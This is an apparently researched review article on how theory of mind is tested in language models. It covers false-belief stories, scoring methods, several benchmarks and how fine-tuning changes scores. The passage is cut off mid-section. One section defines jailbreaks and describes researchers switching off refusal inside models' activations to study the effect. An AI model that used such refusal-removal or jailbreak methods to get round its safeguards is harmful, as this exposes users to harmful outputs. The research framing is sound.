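# Evaluating theory of mind in language models and comparing base and modified models

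## What are theory of mind, base models and modified models?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer mental states such as beliefs and intentions, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People do this routinely without noticing. For example, someone who sees a man pat his pockets at his front door infers that he wants his keys and thinks he has them. Psychologists have tested apes and children for this ability since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next.

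Most of these models exist in several versions. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to follow requests and to decline harmful ones. Outside researchers may retrain it or switch off part of its behaviour to study the effect. Giving every version the same test might show which step improves a model's ability to reason about other people's beliefs and which step, if any, damages it.

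### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to make predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff admitted that this experiment could not show how she did it. Sarah might have worked out what the person wanted, completed a familiar sequence of events, or picked what she would have done herself.

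Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argued that a better test would need a character with a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retells the argument. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and predicts that B, who is looking for food, will try the basket. A may have thought about B's beliefs or only about where the chocolate is. Both ways of thinking lead to the same prediction if B is right about where the chocolate is, and they lead to different predictions only if B is wrong.

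Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 so that children with autism could take it, and their version became the standard one:

Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the chocolate?

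The right answer is the basket, although the chocolate is in the box. A false-belief task is any test like this, in which a character did not see a change and the right answer matches the character's outdated belief rather than the facts.

Each child in the 1983 study heard two stories. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Wimmer and Perner also checked whether the children who failed had simply lost track of the story. Mostly they had not, since only about 20% of the errors among the four- to six-year-olds went with a failure to remember where the object had been at the start. Researchers now build this check into the test as a matched control question, which is about the same story and requires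 reading and memory but no inference about mental states.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), when young children fail, they consistently name the place where the object really is, so they score worse than they would by guessing. The OECS adds that children everywhere progress to consistently correct answers, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict. It remains doubtful whether apes understand them, so Premack and Woodruff's question is still partly open.

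The false-belief task has limits. Bloom and German point out that a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what is in the photograph. They may therefore fail the Sally story because they have trouble setting present facts aside, whether or not beliefs are involved. Children also show signs of understanding other minds well before they pass the task. In a study Bloom and German cite, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often when their parent had been out of the room while someone put it there. Bloom and German argue that the false-belief task tests one aspect of theory of mind, and that psychologists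 can learn much more from a child's success on it than from a failure.

### What it would mean for a model to have it

Success is harder to interpret in a language model than in a child or an animal, partly because people mean different things when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate two claims. Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by a mental procedure *f*, while a model is given a description of the same action and infers *M′* by a procedure *f′*. The weaker claim is that the model gives the same answer as people (*M* = *M′*). The stronger claim is that it reaches that answer by the same computation (*f* = *f′*). They illustrate the difference with multiplication, where a lookup table of correct products matches people's answers without having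 learned to multiply.

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from treating these claims as one. Most of the positive evidence shows models matching human answers, and most of the negative evidence comes from altered stories meant to show that the computation is different, so both sides can be right.

Researchers dispute what *f* is even in humans. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main accounts. In one, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work and test it against experience. In another, they simulate another person by asking what they would do in that person's place, with that person's beliefs and desires. A third account assumes a specialised module in the brain. Cuzzolin criticises engineers for mostly building and testing machine versions of theory of mind without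 first defining it, and he proposes a formal definition. The definition in terms of explaining and predicting behaviour is looser and leaves *f* open. It can therefore be used for both people and programs, but a test score alone can support only the weaker claim.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The result is the base model, which has had no training in answering questions as an assistant would or in refusing requests. Given the Sally story up to the words "Sally looks for the chocolate in the", a base model puts some probability on "basket" and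 some on "box", and a researcher can compare the two.

Everything after this goes by the name of post-training, and the usual stages differ in what the model learns from:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example dialogues. This teaches it to respond as an assistant, in a certain format and style.
- Preference training works from comparisons. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and its behaviour shifts toward what human or AI judges favour.
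- In reinforcement learning the model has no example to copy. It writes its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For safety training, developers use the same techniques as in these other stages, but choose examples and preferences that teach the model to decline harmful requests. They usually mix safety training into the other stages, so outsiders can rarely find a saved copy of a model that has had all of its instruction training but none of its safety training.

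Current pipelines are more complicated than the list suggests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, divides base model training into pretraining, midtraining (further training on a smaller, selected mix of text) and an extension to longer inputs. The developers then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in separate runs to produce a "Think" version that reasons at length and an "Instruct" version that answers directly. They also ran reinforcement learning straight from the base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy this work used, reports that the developers discarded reinforcement-learning prompts that the model already answered correctly too often, because it had too little left to learn from them.

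According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it how to respond. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a version of this on six base models and their post-trained counterparts. He compared the models' answers with the results of simple classifiers applied to their internal states. The classifiers distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. The classifiers were also perfect or nearly perfect in every model at identifying whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Several base models still answered badly on this task, and post-training fixed their answers. In the two models with saved copies from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

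Neither of Laubrock's tasks involves anyone's beliefs, so extending the findings to theory of mind is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one. If a modified model does better than its base on the Sally story, it may have learned something about minds, or it may have become better at using what it already represented to answer the question.

### The kinds of modified model

A modified model is made from a base model, or from another modified model, by training it further or intervening on its internals. Research on theory of mind has mostly compared three kinds.

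Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests, usually including some safety training. Comparing a base model with its final instruction-tuned version combines the effects of all the stages of that training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by testing saved copies of Olmo 2, an earlier family in the same series, after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in the final Instruct form. They gave every copy the same 192 short passages, in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or does not.

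Other researchers train models directly on theory-of-mind questions. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning on three collections of such questions, singly and in every combination, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to the required format. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models of several sizes on the same 3,200 questions, using either supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers or reinforcement learning. In both studies, a correct answer in the required format earned the full reward, whether or not the model's written reasoning made sense.

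A safety-removed model is an instruction-tuned model in which researchers have switched off the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did this to three small models, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, by cancelling the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal while the models ran. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) uses the same kind of removal, but the researchers also strengthened the internal pattern associated with a model agreeing that it is conscious. Much of both papers concerns mind attribution, which means saying that an animal, a machine, the model itself or some other entity has a mind, feelings or consciousness. This differs from theory of mind, since a model can deny that robots have feelings and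 still correctly predict where Sally will look.

A safety-removed model differs from a base model because it still follows instructions and keeps every other change made by post-training. The intervention removes refusal, but other effects of safety training may well remain.

Papers use "base" to mean either the pretrained model or the model an experiment starts from. Laubrock and Kim and colleagues use it in the first sense. Sarangi and Salam use it in the second, calling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the "base model" when they compare it with the versions they trained. That model is already instruction-tuned, so its 43% on one set of questions is the score of an assistant, not a raw text predictor. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts a round of supervised fine-tuning as part of the "shared base" of Olmo 3. From here on, "base model" means only a model trained to predict text, before any instruction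 tuning or safety training, and "starting model" means the unaltered model at the start of an experiment.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the user asked. Safety training aims to make models refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or framing a harmful request so that a model answers it even though it would refuse the plain version. Jailbreak resistance is how reliably the model still refuses. Kim and colleagues call their altered models "jailbroken", but the researchers changed the models internally rather than using jailbreak prompts. The term "safety-removed" avoids confusing the two methods.

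Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. This rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the rate was 14% under ordinary conditions, and giving the model a role to play had effects ranging from a 10-point decrease to a 50-point increase.

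A theory-of-mind score also differs from a resistance score because it measures what a model can work out rather than what it will agree to do. A single modification can change either score or both. Anyone who compares versions of a model therefore has three questions to answer. The first is what a theory-of-mind score means, given that a program might reach the right answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. The second is how instruction tuning, training on the tests themselves and removing refusal each affect that score. The third is whether, when a modified model also has a safety score, we can learn anything from comparing the two scores that we would not learn from each alone.

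## What do theory-of-mind tests ask, and how are they scored?

Rivière, Jones and Trott tested Olmo 2 on 192 short passages from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). That study compared people with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It used newly written stories because GPT-3's training text might have contained familiar ones along with the right answers.

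### One story in sixteen versions

In one story, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it from the garage to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve the wine. The passage stops partway through a sentence about David, and the person or model taking the test has to supply the next word.

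In half of the versions David is out when Marta moves the wine, and in the other half he watches her do it before he leaves. The last sentence either mentions his belief or only describes what he does. This gives four combinations, with these right answers:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the ..." | "David goes to get the wine from the ..." |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: David is out when Marta moves the wine | garage | garage |
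| True belief: David watches Marta move the wine, then goes out | fridge | fridge |

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes this story only in its false-belief version with the "thinks" ending. The other three versions here are modeled on a story about Sean, Anna and a book, which the 2022 paper gives with both states of knowledge and both endings.

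The true-belief versions catch simple strategies. A program that always named the object's current location would get every true-belief passage right and every false-belief passage wrong, for a score of 50%. A program that always named the original location would also score 50%. To score higher, a program has to respond to what David saw, or at least to wording that correlates with it.

The passages also vary in which location is mentioned first and which last. Each story has 16 versions, which combine two states of knowledge, two endings, two possible first mentions and two possible last mentions, so the 12 stories make 192 passages. David takes a drink from the fridge because every passage has to mention each location exactly twice.

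These precautions were necessary. GPT-3 was more likely to choose the original location if the passage mentioned it first. It also leaned toward the original location after "thinks" and toward the current one after "goes to get". In the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" had the same effect on people, and that the effect in people was about as large as the average across the 41 language models they tested. They suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that the book isn't there, because speakers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false. A test with only the "thinks" ending therefore couldn't distinguish this habit of language from reasoning about David.

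### Two ways to score an answer

Log-odds scoring is the comparison of two probabilities already described for "basket" and "box" in the Sally story. For the David story the formula is:

log-odds = log *p*(garage) − log *p*(fridge)

A positive result means the model assigns a higher probability to the garage, the original location, than to the fridge, and a negative result means the reverse. If a location's name has several tokens, the researcher adds up their log probabilities.

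In an invented example, a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 when David was out. The log-odds of "garage" over "fridge", using natural logarithms, are 1.10, so the model correctly favors "garage". When David watched, it gives "garage" 0.08 and "fridge" 0.40. The log-odds are then −1.61, so it correctly favors "fridge".

A second model gives "garage" a probability of 0.20 and "fridge" 0.25 when David was out, and 0.05 and 0.50 when he watched. Its log-odds are −0.22 and −2.30, so it favors "fridge" both times, which is right only when David watched. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as if David's absence had no effect on its probabilities. But his absence does have an effect, because the preference for "fridge" is much weaker when he was out.

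Researchers therefore report both accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of passages on which the log-odds have the right sign. A model is sensitive if its log-odds differ reliably between the false-belief and true-belief versions, after controlling for the ending and the order in which the locations are mentioned. In the 2026 study, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%.

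The alternative is to score the answer the model writes. When David was out, the first model above gave "garage" and "fridge" a combined probability of only 0.40. If it gave "cellar" 0.35, it would write "cellar" and be wrong, even though its log-odds favour the right location. The choice made little difference for GPT-3, which Trott and colleagues scored at 74.5% by log-odds and 73.4% by its most probable next word. It could matter more when comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one, since only the second has been trained to answer questions.

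Log-odds scoring has only two possible outcomes, so guessing gives 50%. Written answers have no fixed chance level because the model can write any word, and a model that never names either location scores zero.

The same is true of people, who also typed a word of their own. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 participants online and gave each a single passage. As control questions, they asked where the object was at the start and at the end. They excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, and 30 more for other reasons. The remaining 613 were right 82.7% of the time, the figure usually given for human performance on these passages. Without any exclusions, it would be 55.8%, well below GPT-3's. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of what attentive readers can do, since most of the wrong answers to the control questions named neither location. Still, whether a model is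 above or below "human level" depends heavily on decisions about whom to exclude.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose David had looked back through the window on his way out and seen Marta move the wine, but she hadn't noticed him. He would know it was in the fridge, but Marta would think he thought it was in the garage. Researchers call the number of nested mental states the order. "Marta thinks that David thinks the wine is in the garage" is second-order, and "David knows that Marta believes that he thinks the wine is in the garage" is third-order.

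*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) introduced Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer (MoToMQA), which tests second- to sixth-order theory of mind and is based on a test for adults. The reader judges whether statements about the characters in a short story are true or false, so guessing gives 50%.

A sixth-order statement is hard to follow whatever it is about, so MoToMQA also includes factual statements with equally complex grammar. For the David story, one might be "The wine that Marta moved out of the garage that David had put it in is now in the fridge." A model that fails on both the mental-state and the factual statements may simply be failing to parse the grammar.

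HI-ToM, another test of higher-order beliefs, has 15 answer options, so random guessing scores about 6.7%. Kim and colleagues tested their safety-removed models on both HI-ToM and MoToMQA. They also compared the models' scores on MoToMQA's factual statements to see whether removing refusal had changed the models' reasoning more generally.

### From a belief to an action

The "goes to get" ending requires the reader to predict an action without any mention of a belief. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a whole test around the difference between knowing someone's mental state and using it. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

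- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The story doesn't include what Mary can see, so the reader has to know that nobody can see inside a closed can. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get 50% right on average.

Most of the larger models Gu and colleagues tested do very well on the awareness question and much worse on the behaviour and judgment questions. In the current version of the paper, GPT-5 scores 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0% on the three questions, and GPT-4o scores 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3%. GPT-4o's judgment score is far below what guessing would produce because, like the young children who name the place where the chocolate really is, it consistently answers from facts that the character doesn't have. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox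 in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even after reasoning through the question in writing.

Models did much better when Gu and colleagues included the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgment. So the models could often work out what the character knew, but didn't use it unless reminded.

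The awareness scores may be misleading because the main character never knows the hidden fact. The right answer to the first question is therefore always "no", and a model that always says "no" would get full marks. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The Trott passages avoid this problem by making each location the right answer half the time.

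### Conversations and pictures

In other tests, such as FANToM, readers have to work out from a conversation who knows what. In an invented example, three friends are planning a party. One leaves to take a phone call, and the other two move the party to Saturday while she is gone. The question is whether she knows the new date when she comes back. Nobody tells the reader that she missed anything, so the reader has to keep track of who was present for each remark.

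*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added pictures and spread the questions over the course of a story, with feedback after some answers. In one story, Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car. While she is queuing, he shouts that he would rather have a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys a robot and tells Leo that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. Leo is disappointed, then opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot. The last question is why he is surprised. The answer is that Leo assumed his mother had heard him, so he took "the toy you asked for" to mean the robot. The models made most of their errors on stories like this at the last question. The most common error was to say that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind, when he actually believed she did know.

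Models answer in their own words, so there is again no fixed chance level. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades each answer against the expected one. Chen and colleagues chose it because it agreed closely with human experts, but its mistakes still affect the scores. They also count a story as correct only if every answer in it is correct, which gives lower scores than scoring each question separately. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of five questions right, independently of the others, would get the whole story right about 77% of the time.

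### Forty-six tasks in one test

Tong, Yue and colleagues (January 2026) designed *CogToM* to cover far more of what psychologists study than false beliefs. It has 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, divided among 46 tasks about emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language such as sarcasm. They tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Since a model may favour an option for its position, they asked every question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

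The early Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. The overall figure hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | What the reader has to understand | Average score of the models | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple desires | One person can want several things | about 95% | 100% |
| Awareness of a reader's knowledge | Someone who hasn't been told something may not know it | over 70% | 86% |
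| Yummy-yucky | Other people may like different things | about 60% | 100% |
| Synesthetic fallacy | Relying on one sense can give a wrong idea of an object | about 50% | 71% |
| Perception tasks | What another person can see from where they are | about 20% (median) | 94% or 100% |

Scores were also clearly lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. The perception tasks were the hardest, with a median score below chance. Tong and colleagues point out that models often do well on tasks that children learn late. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions, but only 62% on a task children master earlier, judging whether someone knows what something is based on whether they have looked at it.

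CogToM's human column gives the share of questions on which two annotators chose the same answer. Two people can agree on a wrong answer, so this isn't a human accuracy score that can be compared with the models' scores. The annotators also judged draft questions, and the researchers later revised or discarded some of those that caused disagreement. For the perception tasks, the paper's text gives 100% agreement and its table gives 93.63%, but both figures are far above the models' scores.

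GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the questions, which is a reason for caution about its own score. Using language models to write tests is now common. Language models wrote the SimpleToM stories, and human annotators accepted only 1,147 of 3,600. Gemini models produced the CoMMET stories and pictures, and people corrected about 567 of the 844 pictures.

The main tests differ in more than their subject matter:

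| Test | Mental state | Answer format | Chance level | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott passages | A true or false belief about a location | Completing a sentence | 50% by log-odds; none fixed for a written word | Where the object was at the start and at the end |
| MoToMQA | Mental states nested two to six deep | True or false | 50% | Factual statements with equally complex grammar |
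| HI-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs | 15 options | 6.7% | Kim and colleagues relied on MoToMQA's factual statements |
| SimpleToM | Awareness of a hidden fact, and its effect on behaviour | Two options | 50% | None for memory; the awareness question allows a comparison within each story |
| CogToM | Seven kinds, from emotions to beliefs | Four options | 25% | None; every question is meant to test a theory-of-mind ability |
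| CoMMET | Seven kinds, plus moral reasoning | Written answers, with pictures | None fixed | Some factual questions within stories, such as which toy is in the bag |

### How well recent models score

In 2024, GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison. Hu and colleagues write that it solved 75% of the false-belief tasks in one study, about as many as a six-year-old, and that it did better than adults on sixth-order statements. On a broader test, *ToMBench* (2024), people averaged 85.4% and GPT-4 75.3%.

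Newer models have outscored the human participants in some of these studies. Chen and colleagues tested models and people without pictures on the CoMMET stories that a reader can follow from the text alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and people scored 76.1%. The people answered only a subset of the stories, and some of their errors came from overthinking a story or missing a detail, so Chen and colleagues treat the human score as a reference point, not an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.1% on stories mainly about beliefs and 100% on those about emotions or desires.

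Claude did much worse on stories like Leo's, which combine a belief about a belief with a desire. It got 57.1% on these, while GPT-5.4 got 47.6% and people got 25.0%. Adding pictures lowered Claude's score to 28.6% and raised GPT-5.4's to 57.1%. The scores in this category move in steps of about 4.8 points, as they would with 21 stories, so Claude's drop amounts to only six stories.

Stories that depend on a picture are harder still. Claude Opus 4.7 got 62.5% of them right, GPT-5.4 got 53.7%, and people got 52.0%. In one story, from the children's test that CoMMET is based on, a girl asks her father for "the big cookie". He can't see the largest cookie, which is on a shelf, so he will pack the medium one, the biggest he can see. Most models, including GPT-5.4, chose the largest.

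*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine existing tests. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 81.5% on CogToM, 72.2% on FANToM, 64.9% on HI-ToM and 49.7% on SimpleToM. These scores are hard to compare without knowing what guessing would score on each test. FANToM questions had two options in this study, so 72.2% is 44% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. HI-ToM questions had 15 options, so 64.9% is 62% of the way. The SimpleToM score could come from guessing, or from getting nearly all the awareness questions right and nearly all the judgment questions wrong.

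This study's ranking of models should also be treated with caution. GPT-3.5, which is several years older than GPT-5.6-Luna, scored slightly higher overall (71.6% against 70.9%). It scored 55.2% on SimpleToM, although Gu and colleagues measured 24.4% for GPT-3.5 on the full test. Chung and colleagues used their own prompts and only 891 of the test's questions, and it isn't clear how much of the gap these differences explain. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by 30 points even when the test and the model have the same names.

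Models now score close to the maximum on several tests, or parts of them. On SimpleToM's awareness question, most of the larger models score above 95%. In CogToM, average scores are mostly between 90% and 100% on questions from tasks that earlier language-model tests already covered, and in CoMMET the strongest models make hardly any mistakes about a single belief, emotion or desire. GPT-5 still had a lot of room to improve at predicting and judging behaviour in SimpleToM, as did the 22 models tested on CogToM's perception tasks, but some of these models now have successors. By contrast, small open models, which researchers modify most often, average 56.4% on the Trott passages. This is so close to chance that a modification could seriously damage a typical model's ability and barely change its accuracy.

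## Does a correct answer show that a model tracks beliefs?

A model can fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure, or pass without having it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test. A psychologist puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead rather than the reflection, the psychologist concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot only to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

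Psychologists would say the mirror test lacks construct validity for the robot, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. A test can have construct validity for one kind of test-taker but not another.

A model that answers "garage" when David missed the move has answered as someone who tracks David's belief would. To conclude that the model tracks it too, one has to assume several more things:

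- The answer depends on what David knows. It changes if the story changes what he knows, and stays the same if the story changes something irrelevant.
- The answer fits the model's other answers about the same story.
- The model links beliefs and desires to actions in the same way whatever the story is about, and whether it is predicting an action or explaining one.
- The model uses what it predicts about someone when it has to act towards them.

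Researchers usually take these things for granted in people. They have now checked each of them in at least a few language models.

### Small changes to the story

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one type of story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original story but failed to recognise that the character in the altered version no longer held the false belief.

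*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, first circulated in 2023 by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, tested models on a wider range of tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's posture. According to Hu and colleagues, the models failed on examples designed to defeat shortcuts, so shallow rules of thumb could explain their successes elsewhere.

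Ullman's examples showed that models could fail in this way, but not how often or on which changes. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, made the method systematic. They wrote seven new false-belief scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five of them Ullman's and five new. With several versions of every story, this made 1,088 questions. They put these to six open models from 2023 and 2024, among them Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down what the character believed after every sentence. These are the average scores:

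| Story | What is different | Direct answer | After writing down beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Another person's belief | The question is about someone else in the story | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated information | The story has extra, irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Automatic change | The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Past pattern | The character can go by what happened before | 50.8% | 51.9% |
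| Late label | The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Transparent container | The character can see inside | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Conclusion from sentiment | The character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Uninformative label | The character can't understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
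| Changed preposition | For example, the object is "on" something instead of "in" it | 32.9% | 24.2% |

Over the whole set, including the unaltered stories, the average for direct answers was 49.9%. The ten alterations alone average about 47%.

Adding irrelevant details barely affected the accuracy of the direct answers, and asking about another person didn't lower it. The models did much worse when a change affected what the character could see or find out. Llama 3 70B got every unaltered question right but only 42.9% of those with a transparent container and 20% of those with a changed preposition. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned how such stories usually end.

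Writing down the character's beliefs raised the score on the unaltered stories by 22 points, but the score on the whole set by only 4. When the beliefs a model wrote down were right, its final answer was more likely to be right, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58 depending on the model. So the wrong answers often came with mistakes in following the story.

The scores for individual models are rough. They move in steps that imply between 8 and 14 questions for each kind of alteration, so Llama 3's 20% is probably two questions out of ten. Some alterations also make the story harder. In one, Esther once told her parents that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. They give her a present and write that they are sure she will like it. The box rattles as if it held something like truffles or licorice, but it contains licorice. The reader has to work out that Esther expects truffles,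 which takes more steps than reading a label.

Newer models do considerably better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The researchers wrote two new stories for each of seven kinds of change, because Ullman's stories had been public for years and might have been in the training data. A correct answer earned one point. An answer earned half a point if it was nearly right or if the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

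On the ten stories from five of the seven kinds, Claude scored 10, R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. Claude was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could switch off, and without it Claude scored 7. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

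On the four stories of the other two kinds, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which earned half a point on two of them. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Presumably the flower now lies on top of the suitcase, where Adu will see it straight away. In its reasoning summary, Claude calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because noticing the difference requires picturing the scene. A simpler explanation fits the summary at least as well: Claude recognised the outline of a famous test and gave its usual answer. Fourteen stories are too few to decide between these explanations, but both older and newer models had trouble with visibility, so it is still a good place to look for shortcuts.

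### The word "thinks"

When a passage ends with "thinks" rather than an action, models are more likely to choose the original location, even if the character saw the move. Rivière and colleagues report this for Olmo 2 13B, averaging its accuracy over copies saved during pretraining. In the false-belief passages, the model was right 67.5% of the time with "thinks" and 29.5% with the action. In the true-belief passages, where the original location is the wrong answer, it was right 50.3% of the time with "thinks" and 78.1% with the action. A researcher who had used only false-belief passages ending in "thinks" might have concluded from the 67.5% that the model was fairly good at tracking David's beliefs.

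The word "thinks" sways people about as much as it sways the average model, with the effect in people at the 49th percentile of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested. So being swayed by "thinks" can't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind, unless it also shows that people lack theory of mind.

People and models differ much more in how far their answers depend on what David saw, an effect that was considerably larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues infer that a learner could pick up the human-sized "thinks" effect from patterns in text alone. The same patterns did not produce a human-sized response to David's absence, although these models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. The sample didn't include the leading commercial models, which might come closer to the human result.

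Trott and colleagues also found that the "thinks" effect tends to be stronger in larger models. A larger model could therefore score higher on false-belief stories that use "thinks" partly because it is more sensitive to the word. Detecting this requires true-belief versions of the stories, where the same sensitivity lowers the score.

### Who put the wine in the garage?

A model that answers correctly because it has followed the story should also be able to answer simpler questions about what happened. Rivière and colleagues checked this with two sets of additional questions, focusing on Olmo 2 13B because it did best on the original passages.

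For one set, they kept all 192 passages but changed the name in the last sentence to that of the character who had moved the object. In the wine story, that sentence would begin "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine to the fridge herself, so the answer is the fridge whether or not David was there, which ought to make the question easy.

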